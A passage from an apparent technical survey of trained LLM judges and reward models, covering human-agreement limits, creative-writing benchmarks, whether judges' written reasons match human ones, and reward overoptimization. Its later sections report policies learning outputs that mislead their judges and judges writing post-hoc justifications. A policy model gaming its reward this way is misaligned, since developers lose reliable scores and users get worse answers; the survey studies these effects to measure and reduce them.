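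- On every comparison, 88.7% of people prefer the same answer. Two raters then agree with probability $0.887^2+0.113^2$, or 80%, and the ideal judge matches a single rater 88.7% of the time.
- On 60% of comparisons everyone agrees, and on the rest people split evenly. Two raters again agree 80% of the time, but the ideal judge also matches a single rater only 80% of the time.

The limit on agreement with votes like those in MT-Bench lies between about 80% and 89%. The self-taught judge, at 78.9%, could be almost at the limit or 10 points below it. To find out, researchers would need enough votes on each comparison to tell which ones people really disagree on.

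### Agreement beyond chance

A judge that guesses is right on half of all pairs, so 79% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When the better answer comes first in half the pairs, the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.5, even for a judge that favours one position. An agreement of 79% then gives a kappa of $0.29/0.5=0.58$. The self-taught judge's kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.58 on MT-Bench and from 0.31 to 0.42 on HelpSteer2. Two experts who agree 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.60.

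The correction for chance agreement matters more when the labels are unbalanced. If raters and a judge each call 80% of answers safe, they would agree on 68% of answers by chance, so 79% agreement would yield a kappa of only 0.34.

HelpSteer's annotators have much higher kappas, 0.878 for the preference version of HelpSteer2 and 0.890 for HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues calculated these with quadratic weights, which make large disagreements count more than small ones:

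$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of cases in which one annotator gives rating $i$ and another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The ratings run from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Annotators who choose −1 and 1 prefer different answers, but their disagreement has a weight of 4, compared with 36 for ratings of −3 and 3. A test of pairwise verdicts would count both cases as complete disagreement.

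Wang and colleagues also removed much of the disagreement before they measured it. For each comparison, they kept only the three ratings closest to each other. If these still differed by more than 2 points, they dropped the comparison as too subjective or poorly judged. This filtering makes sense for clean training data, but it makes kappa far higher than it would be for two ordinary annotators. That kappa can't serve as the human limit for the 71.0% above, especially since that test derived its labels from ratings of single answers.

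### Reader votes on stories

Judging fiction is a harder test because both answers may be free of mistakes. Fein and colleagues collected stories for LitBench from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from a shared prompt and readers vote for the ones they like.

Votes also depend on how long a story has been online and how many people see it. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes had appeared later. They required at least ten votes per story and a clear margin in votes between the two. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the longer story had more votes 65% of the time. A small scalar model trained on a much larger set without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy, well below the same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

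On 2,480 test pairs, the best scalar model agreed with the human votes 78% of the time, and the best answer-only judge did about as well. A reasoning judge reached 72%, or 74% at larger model sizes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, scored 73%.

Fein and colleagues conclude that reasoning introduces noise when a judge assesses stories, but their reasoning judge's lower agreement with human votes may come from its teacher and from training by imitation. It learned to imitate rationales from GPT-4.1, which matched the votes only 70% of the time as a prompted judge, while the answer-only judge learned directly from the votes. Training by imitation also did poorly in several earlier experiments.

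Another explanation lies in the stories themselves. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while many losers were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors seldom decided the outcome. A trace can easily list strengths and weaknesses but leave out whether a joke is funny. The prompted judges' verdicts were correct more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

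Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time, a kappa of about 0.58. They stress that these vote-based labels are implicit preferences, since nobody asked a reader to compare the two stories.

Raychev and colleagues' smaller reasoning judges, trained with GRPO, were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size. This seems to contradict LitBench, but the labels used to measure their accuracy came from the 32-billion-parameter judge, not from readers' votes. Both judges were tested on the same 1,000 pairs, which limits how often the smaller ones could have matched the votes. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the larger judge on 83.2% of pairs. If all its disagreements fell on pairs where the larger judge matched the votes, it matched them on 62% of pairs.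 If they all fell on pairs where the larger judge was wrong, it matched them on 96%. If the disagreements were unrelated to whether the larger judge was right, the figure would be 69%. The result therefore doesn't establish that reasoning improves agreement with readers.

### Expert ratings of creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite of the LitBench finding. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, written by 20 language models in genres from poetry to advertising. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant correct but formulaic and 3 meant creative enough to publish. Before selecting pairs, the researchers removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. They included a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred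 the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

The paper's abstract compares the average accuracy of four scalar models across two languages (52.7%) with the best result of a single reasoning judge in English (81.8%).

| Model | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four scalar models | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| Best scalar model (RM-Mistral 7B) | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from a model distilled from R1 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
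| RM-R1 14B, from a model distilled from R1 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from an instruction model | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The reasoning judges' six scores average 64.6%, so the like-for-like gap is 12 points instead of 29. Most of that 12-point gap comes from one judge. The two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges both write traces but differ by 25 points in English, so writing a trace can't explain the best one's accuracy. Prompted models averaged 53.9%, and those with built-in reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 (48.1% in English), did no better than the others.

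Some of the numbers are also doubtful. The English scores of two scalar models, AceMath and Skywork's Gemma model, are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has only 11 pairs. The paper emphasizes one model's score of 18.2% there, but this would be 2 pairs out of 11.

The researchers intended to match the texts in each pair closely for length, but they did not. In English, the lengths of the preferred texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. At least some pairs must therefore contain texts of very different lengths, which gives a judge a cue unrelated to style.

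### Why the results on writing conflict

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench test different abilities. Fein and colleagues trained every kind of judge on votes from the same forum, so their test measures how well each learns a particular audience's taste. Ying and colleagues tested published models on new material, which measures how well each applies its existing standards to unfamiliar texts. Scalar and answer-only models could be better at learning an audience's taste, and reasoning judges at assessing unfamiliar texts, much as in the earlier comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar data.

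That can't be the full explanation, because neither RM-R1 nor UltraRM was built for LitBench, and UltraRM still scored almost 5 points higher on it. The kind of label probably matters too. The experts in *Beyond Correctness* applied written criteria, such as originality and structure, which a judge can work through in its trace, whereas Reddit readers followed no criteria.

The texts differ as well, since people wrote the LitBench stories and models wrote those in WritingPreferenceBench. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that an existing method for scoring stories picked the preferred one 94% of the time when models had written both, but only 54% of the time when a person had written one.

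Results on other benchmarks also conflict. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a generative verifier fell from 65.7% on reasoning tasks to 62.4% on writing, while a scalar model from Skywork rose from 65.9% to 67.7%. The paper suggests that variations in wording and formatting interfere with generative judges' verdicts on long texts. In *Rewarding Creativity*, however, reasoning judges outperformed a scalar model on expert-annotated stories, scoring 64.5% with 7 billion parameters and 68.3% with 32 billion, compared with 54.1% for the scalar model.

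### Tests with new human ratings

New ratings of newly written answers are the best test of whether a judge agrees with people, because the judge can't have learned the quirks of an existing dataset. Such tests appear uncommon for trained reasoning judges. *Rewarding Creativity* has an expert-annotated set, but two of the broader 2026 studies reuse existing labels. Li and colleagues collected no new ratings for their seven tests, and Raychev and colleagues rely on Reddit votes and a judge trained to predict them.

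Fein and colleagues ran a new study with human raters, but it tested a scalar reward model rather than a generative one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt formed a pair. Between 10 and 13 paid raters compared each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Excluding undecided answers, agreement was 58%, with a kappa of 0.16.

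The same model had matched Reddit votes 78% of the time. The drop is surprising because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two ordinary ones. The model may have learned what Reddit readers like in stories by people rather than what paid raters like in stories by GPT-4.1. The 64 stories may also have been too similar for the raters to have firm preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. The study didn't include a trained reasoning judge.

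## Whether the written reasons match human reasons

A judge can pick the answer people prefer but give reasons they would reject. Wang and colleagues found that many right verdicts come with flawed critiques. In one of their examples, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both answers factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator also chose the first, but because the second blamed the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI.

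### Why verdict-only training allows this

Suppose a judge reads a comparison $s$, writes a trace $z$ and earns 1 for the right verdict $v^*$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,P(v^*\mid s,z)=P(v^*\mid s)$$

*Judging the Justification* points out that two judges that are right equally often get the same reward, no matter how much their reasons differ. A judge that counts characters or steps through code gets no more reward than one that praises the layout, unless the checking makes its verdicts more accurate.

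A model can get a two-way verdict right by guessing, but lucky guesses are rare in mathematics. When Wang and colleagues ran the same check on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, they found very few right answers with invalid solutions.

### Rationale consistency

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure how many of the annotators' reasons a judge recovers, a measure they call rationale consistency. They use the term "deceptive alignment" when a judge gives the right verdict with wrong reasons. In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, but these experiments don't test for goals or an intention to deceive.

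The measurement has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into single, specific reasons. It merges duplicates and drops vague remarks. Each comparison ends up with three to seven reasons, 4.4 on average.
2. The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict.
3. A matching model, Qwen3 Plus, scores how fully each of the judge's reasons covers a human one, from 0 to 1. A reason that only calls an answer "illogical", without saying where, gets 0.
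4. Each reason can have at most one partner on the other list, so a single broad remark can't count several times. The pairing with the highest total score stands.

If comparison $k$ has $n_k$ human reasons and its best pairing has a total score of $S_k$, rationale consistency over $N$ comparisons is

$$\text{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

This measures recall, so a false reason is not penalized except that it uses one of the five places available to the judge. When the annotators gave seven reasons, a judge can recover at most five of them, or 71%.

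In one example, a user asks for powerful ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags, while Answer B offers three short slogans that name the product. The annotators preferred B, and their comments contain four reasons.

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | Missed | Found |
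| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters, B doesn't | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

Both OpenAI models chose B, but o3 gave three of the four reasons, including the one that counts against B, while o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited the emoji and the labels for each option in B's favor, and credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

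Wang and colleagues tested 19 models released over the preceding year. The best model recovered about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini's score on reasons was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but was well behind on reasons.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3, using two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the reasons:

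$$R=\mathbb{1}(v=v^*)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} m_k\,P_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of the $n$ human reasons and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge matches two of them with its first and third reasons, it gets a reward of $(1+2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, the reward is only 0.16. The reward therefore favours judges that put the important reasons first. It is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match.

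The product is necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

They measured rationale consistency on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and on 207 creative-writing comparisons from a different group of annotators.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Verdict-only reward | 0.21 | 0.17 |
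| Verdict times reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Verdict-only training made the judge's reasons less like human ones, even though this judge earned nearly the same verdict reward throughout training as the judge trained with the combined reward. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to label the flaws in each reason. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. This share rose to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. The researchers suggest that the verdict-only judge often picks a winner first and then praises it.

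The combined reward also improved verdicts:

| Starting model | RM-Bench: verdict-only, combined (%) | JudgeBench: verdict-only, combined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6, 86.7 | 70.0, 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9, 87.1 | 75.7, 82.0 |

Better reasoning may not explain all of this gain. When all eight verdicts in a group are right, a verdict-only reward gives no training signal, but the combined reward still gives one if the reasons differ in quality, so the judge learns from more of its comparisons. It also learns from information in the annotators' comments that the labels don't contain.

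Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each 30-billion-parameter judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, where another model grades the answers, the policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% and the policy trained with the other judge scored 62.0%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping intervals.

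### How reliable the measurement is

A language model matches the written reasons to the human reasons. Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with DeepSeek-R1 and got nearly identical results for each judge model ($R^2=0.98$). The choice between these two matching models therefore made little difference to the results, but both could make the same mistakes. Averages over a thousand comparisons also hide errors on single traces, which GRPO uses to compute its rewards. In the earlier test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, a weaker matching model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the human label only 73% of the time when it compared core arguments.

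The human lists also contain almost no praise, because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors. In one example, three annotators comment on two answers about whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotized her ministers. The resulting list has three faults, all in the losing answer, and omits the remark that the other answer names the right politician. A judge that writes "B names the product" instead of "A doesn't name the product" may therefore lose credit for making the same point. This could account for some of the fall from 0.25 to 0.21. It also makes the near disappearance of one-sided praise less impressive, since under the combined reward praise has almost no chance of matching an item on the human lists.

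The gain from 0.25 to 0.37 was measured on a test from the same source as the training data, so the judge may partly have learned what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention. In creative writing, the judge trained with the combined reward scored only 0.01 higher than the untrained judge and 0.08 higher than the verdict-only judge, so outside the training domain the combined reward mainly prevented a decline.

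Human reasons aren't the only valid ones. In the ad example, A's four slogans have at most 95 characters each without their hashtags, so none exceeds 100. The annotators counted the hashtags, but a judge that didn't could defensibly reject their third point. Judges could also disagree about whether hashtags suit an ad, since that is a matter of taste.

People can also write reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between AI answers and then explain each choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One chose an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some explanations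 still fitted the original choice, and others were too vague to match to either answer. The experiment shows that a fluent human explanation is weak evidence of what decided the choice. It doesn't show that ordinary annotators invent their reasons, because the explanation page showed participants only one answer.

### Learning from human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published a month before *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, uses a more lenient reward. A malformed output gets −1, a wrong verdict 0, and a right verdict 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if its core arguments are similar enough to the human critique. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a valid reason the annotator didn't mention therefore still gets at least 1, whereas the product formula would give it nothing.

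Wang and colleagues measure similarity with an F1 score, which falls when the judge adds arguments that the human critique lacks. They had found that judges exploited the measure when rewarded for recall alone. The score in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* may be open to the same exploitation, because extra reasons at the end of the list can raise the reward but never lower it.

Most of Wang and colleagues' 164,000 training comparisons have no human critique. Giving the bonus only where critiques exist made the judge worse than training on verdicts alone. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for the remaining comparisons. They kept updating MetaRM during training because its accuracy fell as the judge's critiques changed.

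For a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding the bonus raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques changed more visibly, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after verdict-only training. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. This fits the growth of one-sided praise under verdict-only rewards.

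Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were useful, which requires no human reasons to compare against. A single judge selected two answers for each prompt. Each judge being tested then criticized them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer guided only by those critiques. On the programming test HumanEval+, critiques from the judge trained with the bonus led to correct programs 87.2% of the time, against 82.3% for the verdict-only judge. On MATH-500, the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%.

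A policy trained with the new judge won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39.4%, averaged over four grading models. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result. With the new method, each training step took 26% longer at 7 billion parameters and 17% longer at 32 billion.

### Ranking analyses without human reasons

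In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a judge, without human reasons, to compare its own analyses. They sample several analyses of a comparison, pair one that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong one, and train the judge to prefer the first. These pairs make up about a fifth of the training data, and the rest is ordinary comparisons of answers.

To judge a new pair of answers, ReflectRM writes eight analyses. It uses the probabilities of each analysis's least likely tokens to pick the most confident one as a reference, then compares each of the other seven with it. ReflectRM decides the verdict by a vote among the analyses that beat the reference.

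| Qwen3-4B judge | Average accuracy, four benchmarks (%) | Right in both orders, five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.7 | 54.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 73.5 | 59.7 |
| With pairs of analyses added | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| With pairs of analyses and the two-stage procedure | 76.4 | 64.5 |

On two benchmarks, the pairs of analyses helped by 1.2 points more than an equal number of extra answer comparisons. The second stage roughly doubles the compute of an ordinary vote over eight traces. When Qin and colleagues replaced its choices with random ones, accuracy fell by one point.

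These results provide little evidence about the quality of the reasons. The two analyses in a training pair always support opposite answers, so the judge can find the better analysis by judging the answers again and choosing the one that agrees with its own verdict. It never has to distinguish a sound argument from a poor one for the same verdict. Qin and colleagues don't compare the analyses with human reasons.

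In *Judging the Justification*, a DPO pair can contrast the best and worst reasoning even when all eight sampled judgments of a comparison have the right verdict. The method splits each trace into claims and scores its soundness, coverage and decision support without using human reasons. Soundness depends on whether the evidence supports the claims, and a conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise. Coverage is the weighted share of important issues that the trace addresses, using a list a model prepared without seeing any trace. Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to establish the verdict. The final score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.62 instead of their average of 0.70.

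A Qwen3-8B judge trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for one trained only on verdicts from the same source data. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right in both orders, the scores were 52.0% and 48.3%. The verdict-only version couldn't use pairs with two right verdicts, about 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs, so it presumably trained on fewer. The method can credit a valid reason that no annotator mentioned. But models do the checking, and an issue that the listing model overlooks won't count.

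### Whether the trace produces the verdict

Even a trace that matches every human reason may have no influence on the verdict, because the judge could pick an answer as soon as it has read both and then write a good justification.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for such idle traces in mathematics and logic puzzles by cutting traces short. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens of a trace with $T$ tokens. Their score is

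$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the model is as sure of its answer before the trace as after it, the score is zero.

The study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with rewards only for right answers. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The study also measured whether another model could recover the answer from the trace alone. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer immediately did at least as well on average as one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 points. On eight tasks where the score had been close to zero, training the model to imitate 64 traces from o3-mini before reinforcement learning raised the score to about 0.4. Adding the score to the reward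 also raised it, without reducing accuracy.

A trace can also contribute to the answer and still be invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems where a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and all the training traces were valid. Among right answers to new problems, 0.5% had an invalid trace when the problem needed 15 operations, and 31.6% did when it needed 23. About half of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity in a step.

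Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces. Models trained on traces with the first 10% of sentences scrambled were as accurate as those trained on clean ones, even on harder problems, although none of their traces was valid. Traces with 30% scrambled were partly unreadable but still helped. Accuracy on 15-operation problems was 75%, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no trace. Traces swapped in from unrelated problems did not help. Models trained on them solved 82% of familiar problems, compared with 88% for models without any trace.

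These findings apply only partly to judging. They show that rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is valid or affects the answer, and guessing right is even easier when there are only two possible verdicts. But the main experiments used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the numerical thresholds don't transfer. A judge that stays undecided until the last token and then becomes certain of one of two verdicts would score only 0.22 on Yu and colleagues' measure, using natural logarithms. The earlier comparisons of judges with and without traces suggest that traces are most likely to have no effect on the verdict in chat, where written reasoning added very little.

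There is less direct evidence on judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as written by a language model and the other as written by an older system. The explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict didn't. When the researchers corrected false labels, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time. This fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries only from those notes.

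However, the ordinary prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. The result is therefore better evidence about prompted judges of this kind than about reasoning judges that write the trace first. The reported size of the changes in wording is also doubtful, because it implies that explanations of the same summaries had strongly opposed meanings by the paper's measure.

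Other experiments suggest that traces contribute to the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On difficult comparisons, the strongest models stayed as consistent or became more so, which may mean they relied less on the written text. However, a consistent judge can still be wrong.

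A model's verdict can also fail to reflect information in its internal states. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trains a small classifier on the internal states of 64 open models. On pairs designed to mislead judges, the classifier agreed with people clearly more often than the judges' own verdicts did. This advantage largely disappeared on tasks with explicit scoring criteria and no misleading surface features. The experiments don't show whether the information the classifier used had any effect on the judges' verdicts.

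## What happens when the judge trains another model

Developers build judges mainly to train policies. Training a policy is a harder test of a judge than any benchmark, where the answers are fixed, because training keeps changing the policy's answers to raise their scores. The judge's mistakes can raise those scores as much as real improvements do.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

The usual RLHF objective, which maximizes reward minus a penalty for drift, has a known solution:

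$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers have a feature that the judge overrates by 2 points, and all other answers score the same. With $\beta=1$, the best policy under this objective shows the feature in 7% of its answers. With $\beta=0.5$ the share is 36%, and with $\beta=0.2$ it is over 99%. Yet the flaw would barely lower the judge's accuracy on the starting model's answers, because only 1% of them have the feature.

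As the policy changes, the judge also has to score answers unlike any in its own training data. This out-of-distribution scoring gets harder the longer policy training runs.

### The gold-judge design

To see when the scores stop reflecting quality, researchers need to know how good the answers really are at many points in training. Human ratings on that scale are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. Their "gold" standard, a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

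The gold score first rose and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each reward model and method. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6, and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10.

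Purely random errors would not produce the fall. If the small model's score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the small model's score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of each apparent gain is real, and the gold score never falls. If it does fall, the errors aren't of this simple kind. They may, for instance, be larger on unusual answers.

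Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. A penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping early. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers later found a similar rise and fall in policies trained with DPO, without a reward model.

The gold judge is only a model too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one in the same way, acknowledges this but argues that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve and can't hide a growing gap between the two. This is true as long as the bias stays fixed, but if the policy learns to exploit a weakness that both judges share, both scores rise together and no gap appears.

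### Policies trained with distilled reasoning judges

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues applied this design to language-model judges, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used GRPO to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not trained on. During training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to another 1,000 prompts.

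Most policies eventually received close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them. Their scores from the gold judge depended on how the training judge had been trained. In the table, "agreement" is Krippendorff's alpha between the training judge and the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Falls after an early peak |
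| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO alone | 85.1 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO alone | 86.0 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

Agreement on fixed answers predicted these results poorly. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but the policies trained with them ended at opposite extremes. The answer-only judge with rubrics (lists of criteria the gold judge wrote for each request) had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still failed.

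Answer-only judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters failed in the same way as the largest one. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drift didn't prevent it either, at any of the four weights that Liu and colleagues tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Policies trained with a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge also declined, though less than those trained with an answer-only judge of that size. On average, judges distilled from the gold judge's short or medium-length traces trained worse policies than judges distilled from its long traces, and the shortest traces led to the worst policies.

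Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps of training with the long-trace judges, then climbed quickly. But Liu and colleagues found that the high scores came from outputs that misled the judges rather than from better answers. The effect carried over to Arena-Hard-V2, which GPT-4.1 graded in this experiment. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, while Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

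The gold score therefore measured how closely a small judge had copied the gold judge, including its weaknesses. Policies trained with answer-only judges presumably exploited errors that the gold judge didn't make, so their gold scores fell. Policies trained with distilled judges exploited errors that both judges made. The second outcome may be worse for a developer, who can't detect it from the scores.

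Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with judges that compare two answers. They rewarded each answer by the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Of the two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judges, the one that reasoned matched the gold judge's choice on 94.8% of pairs and the other on 90.0%. Only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly. With eight answers per prompt, comparing every pair made training about six times slower.

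### Answer-only judges that train higher-rated policies

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues reported almost the reverse for short stories. Their answer-only gold judge learned from Reddit votes. On fixed pairs of stories, their reasoning judges, trained with GRPO, agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges trained with SFT did.

The researchers trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and learns from the judge's choice between them. The judge reads the pair in both orders, and the program drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. This method uses the verdicts directly, without converting them into scores.

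The gold judge then compared stories from different policies and from different points in training. Raychev and colleagues summarized its verdicts as Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. The policy trained with an answer-only judge reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
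|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they don't include the variation that retraining each policy would add.

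The policies trained with reasoning judges were also less stable. They lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run where both models had 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge rated the policy higher and higher between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training another model. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy, according to the gold judge, than a later version with 82.3%. This is a single comparison, so it doesn't establish how often a more accurate judge produces a worse policy.

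Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of its five highest gold ratings was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger policies may start exploiting a judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training.

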